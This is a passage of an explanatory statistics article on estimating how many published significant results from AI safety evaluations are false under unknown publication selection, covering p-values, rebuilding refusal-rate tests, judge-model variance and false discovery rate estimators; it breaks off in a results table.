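# Auditing the reported significance of AI safety evaluations when the selection rule behind published results is unknown

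## Background: p-values, false discoveries and selective publication

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system behaves in dangerous or unwanted ways, and whether a remedy helps. An evaluator may measure how often a language model assists with harmful requests or deceives users, or how much a new training method reduces either behavior. These measurements vary by chance, so researchers can apply significance tests to them. Outsiders see only the results that someone chose to publish, so an auditor has to estimate how many of the significant ones are false without knowing what the evaluators left out. The methods for attempting this come from the study of publication bias in psychology and medicine, and they rely on a few ideas from elementary statistics.

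### What a p-value measures

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to an ordinary model and 200 to a version with extra safety training. The ordinary model complies 40 times and the retrained one 24 times. The training may have worked, or the gap of 16 may be luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03 here, so if the training had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about 3% of such comparisons.

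*The ASA Statement on p values* (American Statistical Association, 2016) adds that this probability holds "under a specified statistical model". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes among the model's assumptions that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. If the evaluator ran twenty comparisons and showed only the best one, the printed 0.03 no longer has its textbook meaning. If there is no real effect in any of the twenty, the chance that at least one gives 0.03 or less is about 46%.

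Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, the significance level. At this level, 5% of tests of effects that do not exist come out significant. The share of significant findings that are false is a different quantity and need not be 5%. Misreadings of this kind are very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals, and found misreadings in every group, including the belief that a p-value is the probability that there is no effect. In one of those studies, 80% of the people who taught research methods accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result.

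### One thousand tests

The number of significant findings that are false depends on two quantities that the significance level does not determine. One is the null share (π0), the share of all tests run, published or not, in which there is no real effect. The other is power, the probability that a test of a real effect comes out significant. Power rises with the size of the effect and the amount of data.

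Take 1,000 tests with a null share of 80% and power of 80%. In 800 of them there is nothing to find, and 5% of those, or 40, come out significant anyway. In the other 200 there is a real effect, and 160 detect it. That makes 200 significant results, of which 40 are false. If all 200 reach print, the false discovery rate (FDR), meaning the expected share of false findings among the published significant results, is 20%. In general, when every significant result has the same chance of publication:

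FDR = 0.05 × π0 / (0.05 × π0 + power × (1 − π0))

Nobody in this example cheated or botched a test. The rate is high because true findings have to come from a small group of tests and false ones come from a large group. Changing the two inputs moves it a long way:

| Null share | Power 80% | Power 50% | Power 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| 90% | 36% | 47% | 69% |

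The popular misreading is nearly right in the top left corner, but only by coincidence. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 t-tests (the usual test for comparing two group averages) at each setting and got similar figures for null shares of 50% and 90%. Power was 0.78 with sixteen observations per group and 0.22 with four. An auditor can often estimate power roughly from sample sizes, but the null share is harder to estimate because it depends on how good a field is at guessing what will work.

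*Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences Drawn from Tests* (Sterling, 1959) warned that if non-significant results stay unpublished, researchers unaware of earlier failures may repeat a test until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) described the extreme case, in which the null share is 100%, journals are filled with the 5% of studies that are false alarms, and the other 95% stay in file drawers. Sorić (1989) used the number of tests run to derive an upper limit on the share of discoveries that are false. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) named the false discovery rate (FDR) and defined it as the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of significant results, V is the number of those that are false, and the ratio is set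 to zero if no result is significant.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined the ratio of real to absent effects, power and bias in one formula. Bias means the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but are reported as one because of flexible analysis or distorted reporting. In the example, a bias of 10% turns another 76 null tests and 4 tests of real effects into "findings", which raises the FDR from 20% to 41%. Ioannidis listed reporting only the "best" results from methods still under experimentation as a danger sign, and gave artificial intelligence as the example. The title's claim rested on assumed inputs and remains disputed. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, used published p-values to estimate a maximum of 13% for trials in leading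 medical journals.

### The shape of a pile of p-values

Nobody can point to the 40 false findings among the 200. Collectively, though, the p-values carry some information, because tests of real and absent effects scatter them differently. When there is no effect, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so as many land between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.91 and 0.92. When there is an effect they pile up near zero, and the pile is steeper the higher the power. A large collection is therefore a mixture of a flat layer and a spike. Cao, Yi and Habiger (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values*, use a common form of this mixture model:

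F(t) = π0 × t + (1 − π0) × t^γ

F(t) is the share of all p-values, before any selection, that are no larger than t. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the steepness of the spike. Power is the chance that a real effect gives a p-value of 0.05 or less, so power equals 0.05^γ, and a power of 80% corresponds to a γ of about 0.074. For the 1,000 tests the model gives this histogram of significant results, rounded to whole numbers:

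| p-value | No real effect | Real effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0125 | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| 0.0125 to 0.025 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.025 to 0.0375 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.0375 to 0.05 | 10 | 3 | 13 |

So a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence that a finding is true. Three in four of the results closest to 0.05 are false, compared with about one in fifteen of those closest to zero. This pattern also makes it possible to estimate how many findings are false, because the histogram's height near 0.05 comes mostly from the flat layer, which consists of the false findings.

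The curve t^γ is used for convenience, and actual tests need not follow it. In Colquhoun's simulations with a power of 0.78, about 1.4% of the tests of a real effect gave a p-value between 0.045 and 0.05, compared with only 0.7% under the curve with the same power. True findings near 0.05 can therefore be twice as common as the model implies, so an auditor who treats results in that region as null will overstate the FDR somewhat.

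### The selection rule

The histogram so far assumes that all 200 significant results are published. A selection rule, written μ(p), replaces that assumption with the relative probability that a result with p-value p is published and collected. Only relative probabilities affect the histogram's shape. If journals published a random tenth of the significant results, every bar would shrink by the same factor and the expected FDR would still be 20%. The usual assumption is the p-below-0.05 rule, under which only significant results are published and all of them are equally likely to be.

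Cao and colleagues allow many other rules, provided that μ(p) never rises as p rises. This restriction suits fields where significant results are more likely to be published. It may suit safety evaluations less well, because a developer who wants to show that a model is harmless has a reason to prefer tests that detected nothing. Greenland and colleagues note that a p-value may also be large because someone selected it for being large. The rule also depends only on the p-value, so a true and a false finding with the same p-value are equally likely to be published.

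Now suppose that evaluators publish every result with a p-value below 0.025 but only half of those between 0.025 and 0.05, perhaps because reviewers distrust a p-value of 0.04. The selection ratio, ρ, is the probability that a result between 0.025 and 0.05 is published divided by the probability that one below 0.025 is, so here ρ is 0.5. The number of published results above 0.025 falls from 28 to 14, about 7 in each of the two bars, which leaves 186 published findings. Of these, 30 are false, so the FDR among published results falls to 16%.

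In the published results, the share of significant p-values above 0.025 has dropped from 14% to 7.5%. A field with the same power that published all its significant results would show nearly the same share, 7.7%, if only half of its tests had no real effect, and its FDR would be 6%. An auditor who assumes that every result with p below 0.05 was published, and relies on this share, will therefore estimate an FDR of 6% when the true figure is 16%. A finer histogram would have a sudden step at 0.025 that could reveal the actual selection rule, but with 186 results the step amounts to a handful of papers.

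### False findings, inflated effects and missing null results

Complaints about selective publication often conflate false findings with hidden evidence, two harms that need separate treatment. False findings are claims of effects that do not exist. In the example, 40 of the 200 significant results would be false even if all 1,000 results were published. Hiding the non-significant results removes evidence that readers might have used to identify those 40.

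Effect inflation, the amount by which published effects exceed the true ones because of selection, also affects true findings. Chance makes some measurements of a real effect too large and others too small, and the large ones are more likely to reach significance at 0.05. Colquhoun set the true difference between two groups at 1.0 and averaged only the significant results. The average was 1.14 at a power of 0.78, about 1.4 at 0.46 and about 1.8 at 0.22. The effect was real in every case, so the FDR was zero, but a reader who saw only the significant results would have overestimated the effect by as much as 80%. Lane and Dunlap recognized the problem in 1978 and concluded that estimating effect sizes is impractical unless journals stop using significance as a criterion for publication.

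The 800 non-significant results consist of 760 tests of absent effects and 40 failures to detect a real one. Without them, a reader cannot distinguish a remedy that nobody has tried from one that has failed five times. The reader also loses the count of tests, which is needed to limit how many of the significant results could be false. If n tests give r significant results at significance level α, Sorić's formula puts the false share at no more than (n/r − 1) × α/(1 − α). With 1,000 tests and 200 significant results, the maximum is 21%, just above the true 20%, and computing it does not require knowing the null share or the power. As Schimmack and Bartoš explain, the worst case is a power of 100%, because every non-significant result then comes from a test with no real effect. The bound is only as accurate as the count of tests, which published papers alone do not supply.

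### The auditor's question

An auditor of AI safety evaluations starts with a set of published significant results, but has no reliable count of the tests behind them and no record of the rule used to select them. The auditor therefore needs to estimate what share of the findings is false, and how inflated the true ones are, under each plausible selection rule. The auditor can then check whether any conclusion worth acting on holds under all of those rules.

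The auditor first collects the results and converts them to p-values, then estimates the false discovery rate (FDR) on the assumption that results are published only when p is below 0.05. The auditor also works out how the bias and variance of that estimate change if the assumption is wrong, and checks these calculations against data from psychology and medicine. The next step is to determine whether the selection rule can be inferred from the published results. If it cannot, the auditor has to recompute the FDR under a range of plausible rules and put bounds on effect inflation before reporting anything. No published study appears to have applied this whole procedure to AI safety results, so its use there rests partly on analogy with the fields where statisticians developed it.

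## Collecting safety evaluation results and turning them into p-values

### Choosing the claims

The auditor must first define the set of claims for which to estimate the FDR. One workable set is every claim, published between two fixed dates, that one model or training method produces less of some harmful behavior than another, such as "Model A refuses harmful requests more often than model B." Claims like "Model A shows no sign of deceiving users" need a separate list, because they rest on tests that found no significant effect, and selection among those tests may favor large p-values.

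*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, the standard sets of prompts or tasks on which evaluators run models, and an auditor can start looking for results there. The nearest precedent for the screening is *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a study of capabilities. It started from 112,303 records in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers, and kept the 18,574 that passed a preregistered inclusion rule. It measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available and did not collect p-values, but an auditor can still copy its procedure. The preregistration is the most important part to copy, because it makes it hard to change which papers are included after seeing the results. *Frontier Lag* also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts framed their conclusions around "AI" as a category instead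 of particular models. A p-value applies only to the comparison that someone ran, so the auditor should write down each claim in terms of the particular models tested.

Each paper or report then contributes one main result. Without that limit, a single long system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model) could outweigh twenty short papers. A simple rule is to take the first comparison in the abstract or summary that fits the population, and to choose it before looking at its p-value. Two people should code at least a sample independently, because coding is hard to do consistently. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts coded papers that introduce benchmarks. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged only 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

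The alternative is to keep every result and weight it. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) used 291 estimates from 42 studies of school closures. They gave each study the same total weight in their subgroup averages and allowed for dependence within studies throughout. This approach uses more of the data, but most FDR estimators take a plain list of p-values, and one result per report is easier for others to check.

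For each result the auditor records the p-value, whether the test was one-sided or two-sided, and how precisely the report printed it. A one-sided test counts only gaps in the predicted direction as extreme, so for a symmetric test its p-value is half the two-sided one. Mixing the two kinds would distort the histogram. The auditor should convert everything to two-sided values but keep the original too, since that is the number the people deciding on publication saw. Rounded values become intervals:

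| Printed in the report | Two-sided p-value to store |
|---|---|
| p = 0.03 | 0.025 to 0.035 |
| p = 0.03, one-sided | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| p < 0.001 | 0 to 0.001 |
| p < 0.05, or a star | 0 to 0.05 |
| "not significant" | 0.05 to 1 |

A p-value reported as 0.05 is hard to use because it could be anything between 0.045 and 0.055. The result may not be significant, and it falls in the region that most affects the FDR estimate. A result reported only as "p < 0.05" can be counted as significant but can't be placed within the histogram. Scripts can collect p-values faster than people can, though statisticians still dispute what the p-values mined from medical abstracts represent.

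### How few evaluations report a test

Many entries will have no p-value to record. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Of these, 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure includes papers that gave only error bars, so the share that reported a p-value is presumably lower.

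The 16% figure may not apply to safety evaluations, because only 8.1% of the benchmarks measured alignment and the review did not cover system cards. A newer count is hard to find. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey from June, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a paper from September, both still rely on the 16%. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a reported difference is not necessarily noise just because it lacks an uncertainty estimate. Cost partly explains why these estimates are missing from tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that report scores without confidence intervals or significance tests.

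An auditor who kept only the papers that report p-values would be studying a small and probably unusual group of authors. Computing the missing p-values lets the auditor include the other papers, but it changes what the selection rule means. Authors who never computed a p-value cannot have used it to decide which results to publish. They may have selected results by the size of the gap, which is related to the p-value, but the p-value also depends on the number of prompts.

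Rebuilding p-values works best with item-level data, meaning each model's result on each prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, a format for storing such data with separate fields for prompts, responses, models and scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that links each run's summary record to a record of the outcome for every sample. However, the repository's format, as reproduced in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), requires the score but makes the uncertainty and the item-level file optional.

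An auditor could also misuse a repository by generating thousands of comparisons that nobody published as findings. Those comparisons did not go through the selection being audited. It is safer to use the repository only to rebuild tests of claims made elsewhere.

### Rebuilding a test from two refusal rates

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas that most later work builds on. They treat the prompts as a random draw from a much larger unseen population. Take the two models from the earlier example, which refused 160 and 176 of 200 harmful requests, or 80% and 88%. If each model had received its own set of prompts, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation) would be

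SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A = √(rate_A × (1 − rate_A) / n)

and likewise for B. This gives 3.6 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is 2.2 standard errors, for a p-value of 0.028.

In fact both models received the same prompts. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, and a comparison prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. Suppose the item-level file gives these counts:

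| | Retrained model refuses | Retrained model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model refuses | 152 | 8 |
| Ordinary model complies | 24 | 16 |

Give each prompt a difference d of +1 if only the retrained model refused, −1 if only the ordinary model did, and 0 if they agreed. With d̄ as the average difference, the paired standard error is

SE_paired = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n × (n − 1)) )

The 24 plus ones, 8 minus ones and 168 zeros give a standard error of 2.8 points and a p-value of 0.004. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests McNemar's test. This test ignores the 168 prompts on which the models agreed and computes how often fair coin flips would split the other 32 at least as unevenly as 24 to 8. Its mid-p version, which gives the observed split half weight, gives a p-value of 0.005.

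Now suppose that the evaluators wrote 50 requests and phrased each in four ways. The 200 prompts then contain fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that refuses one phrasing will often refuse the others. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group of related prompts before squaring them:

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (sum of d − d̄ within the group)² )

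The standard error rises to 3.8 points if the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, and to 5.5 points if all four phrasings always give the same difference.

| Method | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.6 | 0.028 |
| Paired | 2.8 | 0.004 |
| Paired, clustered, correlation 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.037 |
| Paired, clustered, correlation 1 | 5.5 | 0.15 |

All four rows describe the same refusal rates, 80% and 88%. The correction can be just as large in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the naive one.

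Often an auditor will have only the two rates, but these still limit the possible p-values. Models that complied with 40 and 24 of the same 200 prompts must have disagreed on at least 16 prompts and at most 64, so McNemar's p-value is between less than 0.0001 and just under 0.05. The auditor can store that range as an interval, as with any rounded value. Accounting for clustering could still make the result non-significant.

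*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports, from millions of question-level results, that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score, so the second can be used to estimate the first. The ordinary model's standard error is 2.8 points, which matches the value from the item-level counts. The retrained model's is 2.3, so the match is partly luck. Wang proposed the rule for tests with right and wrong answers, and it would still need to be checked on refusals.

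The standard-error calculations also assume that averages follow a normal distribution, which is accurate only with many prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this assumption on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The calculations are especially unreliable for scores near 0 or 100%. For example, a model that refuses all 20 prompts gets a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to refuse every other prompt. Safety evaluators constantly face this problem because most current models refuse most plainly harmful requests.

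Suppose one model refuses all 20 prompts and another refuses 16 of them. The paired formula gives a p-value of 0.03. McNemar's mid-p is 0.06, because the models differ on only four prompts, and four coin flips landing the same way is not that unusual. Whether the result counts as significant at the 0.05 level therefore depends on the method.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small comparisons. In later simulations, Arawjo found that the simpler Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case accuracy for paired yes-or-no scores. Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p for the p-value of a single such comparison on 15 to 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. Estimating the FDR requires p-values rather than intervals, so mid-p seems the sensible default for small yes-or-no evaluations of unrelated prompts.

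### These prompts, or prompts like them

A significance test must also specify which kind of accuracy it concerns. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions of a similar kind. Wang gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model would repeat its answers if asked again. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, but a gap of two is well within what chance could produce if the test is meant to show which model is better on similar questions in general.

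Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks. Uncertainty was larger for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because it includes the chance involved in which questions ended up in the benchmark. According to NIST's *New Report* announcement, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but overestimates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

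A collection that mixes the two targets would contain p-values for different hypotheses. The auditor should generally choose generalized accuracy, because a claim that a model "refuses harmful requests more often" is hardly ever about 200 particular prompts. However, this choice treats the prompts as a random sample, and Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of benchmarks. If evaluators chose prompts because earlier models had failed on them, nobody can say exactly which wider population the p-value describes.

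Published intervals often describe performance only on the tasks that were run, without saying so. If an evaluator reruns the same tasks several times and reports the spread, the interval measures only the variation between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalyzes Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent leaderboard whose intervals include only this variation. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that runs the agent, the intervals separated none of the pairs. If a report gives only a rerun interval, the auditor should discard it and rebuild the test from the task scores.

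*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses multilevel Bayesian models to represent repeated answers within prompts, prompts within topics, and topics within broader domains all at once. Results from one topic can then inform the estimate for another, which helps when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. The paper argues that adding error bars and t-tests to current practice would not be enough, because those methods assume larger and simpler datasets than evaluators usually have.

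They may well be right, but such a model outputs a probability distribution for the effect, not a p-value. An auditor could divide the width of a 95% interval by 3.9 to get an approximate standard error, then compute a p-value from that. However, the model has already pulled the estimates toward one another, so the resulting p-values would not behave like the others in the collection. Going back to the item-level data is better if the evaluators released it.

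### P-values that would distort the estimate

An evaluator can follow all of this advice and still produce p-values unsuitable for FDR estimation. Estimation requires p-values to be uniformly distributed when there is no effect, and results to be roughly independent.

Tests that share a benchmark are not independent. Suppose several papers compare new models with the same baseline model, using the same published baseline score. If that score happened to fall two standard errors below the baseline's true rate, about 22% of equally good models would appear significantly better, whereas normally only 5% would appear significantly better or worse. Across many baselines, good and bad luck average out, so the expected number of false findings stays the same. But an estimate based on a few popular benchmarks can be far off in either direction, and its reported margin of error will be too small.

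The number of comparisons grows quickly. Arawjo notes that testing every combination of eight models and five prompts against every other takes 780 comparisons, all on the same items. Taking one result per paper removes most of these, but results from different papers are still dependent when they use the same benchmark. One sign of this problem is an FDR estimate that jumps when the auditor drops one benchmark. To get a margin of error that accounts for this dependence, the auditor can resample whole benchmarks instead of single results.

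Variance that the evaluators left out is a more serious problem because it changes the shape of the histogram. Many safety evaluations use a language model, called a judge model, to grade the responses. Messing graded 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate with three judge models and several wordings of the grading prompt. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

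At the lower figure, 53%, every gap would look about twice as many standard errors wide as it should, and tests of absent effects would be significant 36% of the time. Two-thirds of these false alarms would have p-values below 0.0125. An estimator that estimates the number of false findings from the histogram's height near 0.05 would therefore count most of the false alarms as real effects. The FDR estimate would be too low, and the error would not be visible in the histogram.

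The calculation is probably too harsh for comparisons between two models. If the same judge grades both, its general strictness affects both scores and largely cancels out, but any leniency toward one model's style does not. Messing's analysis does not separate out that leniency.

More data does not fix the problem. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Messing found that 95% intervals from a single judge and a single prompt did reasonably well with 100 matches but contained the all-judge average only 78% of the time with 2,000. A judge that agrees well with human graders can still produce many false positives. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1 produced false positives about 37% of the time.

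The auditor therefore has to check the methods section for results graded by one judge, with one grading prompt and no human labels for calibration. For such results it makes sense to recompute the p-value with a doubled standard error, which raises the paired p-value in the worked example from 0.004 to 0.15. Evaluators who deliberately pick the judge or prompt that gives the most favorable result add a further distortion, which should be treated as part of the selection rule.

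Very large samples also make the histogram uninformative. Luskova and colleagues tried to use the distribution of significant p-values to detect selective reporting, but could learn nothing from it because the median sample had 50,000 students and nearly all the p-values were close to zero. Automated safety tests could have the same problem. With 100,000 prompts per model, the difference between compliance rates of 12.0% and 12.5% has a p-value below 0.001. In a collection of such results, the bars near 0.05 are almost empty, and the FDR estimate is close to zero under nearly any selection rule.

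That estimate may be literally correct. All these tests use a null hypothesis of exactly zero difference, and hardly anyone believes that two separately trained models refuse at exactly the same rate. If no true difference is zero, the share of true nulls and the FDR are both zero, however trivial the findings are. A difference of exactly zero is more plausible when testing a training method that might do nothing. For comparisons between different models, the warning sign is a near-zero FDR alongside tiny effects.

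A better null for those comparisons is that the difference is no more than a stated margin. With a margin of 2 points, the worked example's gap exceeds the margin by 6 points, or 2.2 paired standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015. The half-point gap on 100,000 prompts is far from significant. However, the false layer of the histogram is no longer flat under this null. When the true difference lies inside the margin, the significant p-values lean toward 0.05, so an estimator that assumes flatness will overstate the FDR. The auditor has to set the margin before collecting any results, because a 1-point margin and a 5-point margin would produce different lists of significant findings from the same papers.

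## Estimating the false discovery rate from significant results

The auditor can use the p-values to estimate what share of the significant results are false. Statisticians have used three main methods to do this with published results. All three ignore non-significant results, since nobody knows how many are missing, and all three assume the p-below-0.05 selection rule. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* that z-curve, the newest of the three, makes this assumption only implicitly.

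### Counting p-values above a cut-off

For the simplest estimate, the auditor keeps the p-values up to 0.05, picks a cut-off λ between 0 and 0.05, and finds the share of the kept p-values that lie above λ. Multiplying that share by 0.05/(0.05 − λ) gives the estimate:

Estimated FDR = (number of p-values between λ and 0.05) / (number up to 0.05) × 0.05 / (0.05 − λ)

Schweder and Spjøtvoll introduced this kind of count in 1982 to estimate the null share when every p-value is visible, and Storey developed it in 2002 for work on false discovery rates. Hung and Fithian adapted it to published results in 2020. They divided each significant p-value by 0.05, so that the values ranged from 0 to 1, and then applied the old method.

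In the earlier example, 1,000 tests produced 200 significant results, 40 of them false, so the true FDR is 20%. With a cut-off of λ = 0.025, 28 of the 200 p-values (14%) lie above it. The multiplier is 2, so the estimated FDR is 28%.

The multiplier is two because the false findings form the flat layer of the histogram. If every significant result has the same chance of publication, the p-values of false findings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half of them should lie above 0.025. In the example, 20 false findings do, and doubling 20 gives the correct total of 40. But 8 true findings also have p-values above 0.025. The method counts these as false too, so it doubles 28 instead of 20 and estimates 56 false findings.

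Under the mixture model from the background section, Cao and colleagues give the size of this error as

Bias = 0.05/(0.05 − λ) × (1 − π0) × (0.05^γ − λ^γ) / (0.05 × π0 + (1 − π0) × 0.05^γ)

The second part of the formula is the number of true findings with p-values above λ, as a share of all significant results. It can't be negative, so when the p-below-0.05 rule holds, the estimator overestimates the false discovery rate on average. The error disappears only if power is 1. In this model, that means γ is zero and every test of a real effect gives a p-value of practically zero, so no true findings have p-values above λ.

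Low power makes the estimate much too high. With a null share of 80% and power of 20%, half the significant results are false, but the estimate averages 81%. If every effect were real and power were still 20%, the FDR would be zero, but the estimate would average 62%. A low estimate therefore suggests that the FDR is low, provided that the assumed selection rule is correct, but a high estimate may only reflect low power.

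Moving λ closer to 0.05 leaves fewer true findings above it but also leaves less data. For the 200 results in the example, if they are independent:

| λ | Results expected above λ | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 31% | 4 points |
| 0.025 | 28 | 28% | 5 points |
| 0.0375 | 13 | 27% | 7 points |
| 0.045 | 5 | 26% | 11 points |

Most of the upward bias remains even at a λ of 0.045, where the estimate depends on about five papers. A λ of 0.025 looks like a reasonable compromise here. It also falls exactly between the values that authors round to 0.02 and those they round to 0.03, whereas a result printed as "p = 0.01" could fall on either side of a cut-off of 0.01. The auditor has to leave out results printed only as "p < 0.05," whatever the cut-off.

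### Fitting a curve to the true findings

Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, tried to avoid counting true findings as false by modeling their p-values as well. They described the significant p-values as a mixture of two curves:

f(p) = FDR × 1/0.05 + (1 − FDR) × g(p; a, b)

The first term is the flat layer of false findings. In the second, g is a beta distribution cut off at 0.05, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The curve t^γ used above is the special case in which a equals γ and b equals 1. (Jager and Leek write π0 for the share of significant results that are false. Here that quantity is the FDR, and π0 is the share of nulls among all tests.)

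Maximum likelihood estimates the FDR, a and b together by finding the values that make the observed p-values most probable. The usual procedure, the EM algorithm, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. First, it uses the current curves to calculate the probability that each result is false. In the example, the correct curves give a probability of 8% for a p-value of 0.001 and 73% for one of 0.04. Second, it sets the FDR to the average of these probabilities across all results and refits the beta curve, giving more weight to the results that are probably true.

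This approach can use rounded p-values and those reported only as upper limits, because each one contributes the probability of its whole interval. Jager and Leek had to assume that an author's decision to round does not depend on the p-value. That assumption is doubtful for results just under 0.05, where an author has an obvious reason to mark the result with a significance star instead of printing the exact value.

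If the p-values of true findings follow a beta curve, then with enough data the mixture should settle on 20% in the example, compared with 28% from the simple estimator. However, the beta curve is flat when a and b both equal 1, and tests with very low power also produce p-values that are spread almost evenly. The two parts of the mixture then look alike, and the data can hardly determine how much belongs to each. Fitting can also fail. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* (Hall and Hendricks, 2020) applied the method to 143 medical journals and dropped 35 because the algorithm did not converge for at least one year of data.

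### From a discovery rate to a maximum

Bartoš and Schimmack (2022), in *Z-curve 2.0*, use a less direct method. They first estimate the discovery rate, which is the share of all tests run, published or not, that were significant (20% in the example). They then use Sorić's formula to convert it into a maximum FDR.

Z-curve turns each p-value into a z-score, the distance of the measured effect from zero in standard errors. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96 and one of 0.004 becomes 2.88. If a true effect lies μ standard errors from zero, repeated measurements of it follow a normal curve centered on μ with a standard deviation of 1. The method uses seven such curves, centered on the whole numbers from 0 to 6. The first represents tests with no real effect, which are significant 5% of the time. The next four correspond to powers of about 17%, 50%, 85% and 98%, and the last two to nearly 100%. The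 software cuts off all seven curves at 1.96 and searches for the mix that best matches the significant z-scores.

It then extends the curves below 1.96 to estimate how many tests went unpublished. Suppose the software attributes 40 of the 200 significant results to the curve at 0 and 160 to the curve at 3. Only 5% of the tests in the first group reach significance, so 40 significant results imply 800 tests. In the second group 85% reach significance, so 160 significant results imply about 188 tests. The total is 988 tests, which gives a discovery rate of 20%. Both estimates are very close to the true figures.

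To convert a discovery rate of 30%, take 100 tests, of which 30 are significant. In Sorić's worst case, the other 70 all come from tests with no real effect. Those 70 are 95% of all such tests, so there must be about 73.7 of them, and the 3.7 that are not among the 70 are false findings. Dividing 3.7 by 30 gives 12%. In one line:

Maximum FDR = (1/discovery rate − 1) × 0.05/0.95 = (1/0.30 − 1) × 0.0526 ≈ 0.12

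Schimmack and Bartoš prefer to estimate a maximum FDR because they then don't have to distinguish effects of exactly zero from tiny effects that weak tests almost never detect. This makes the answer less specific, since a maximum of 12% is compatible with a true FDR of 3%.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few results. Each significant result at 0 implies 20 tests, while each result at 3 implies only 1.2. If the software had attributed 30 results to the curve at 0 instead of 40, the discovery rate would have been 25% and the maximum FDR 16%, which is below the true 20%. If it had attributed none to that curve, the maximum FDR would have been about 1%.

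### The two models on simulated p-values

Schimmack and Bartoš compared z-curve with Jager and Leek's mixture on simulated data. They varied the true FDR from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point and generated 10,000 significant p-values at each setting. The power of the simulated tests varied as widely as estimates from actual clinical trials suggest it does in practice. They also made the p-values progressively less precise, as authors do in print. The table gives the root mean square error (a measure of the typical distance between the estimate and the true FDR) and the bias, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

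| How the p-values appear | Z-curve error | Z-curve bias | Mixture error | Mixture bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.07 | +0.04 | 0.21 | +0.17 |
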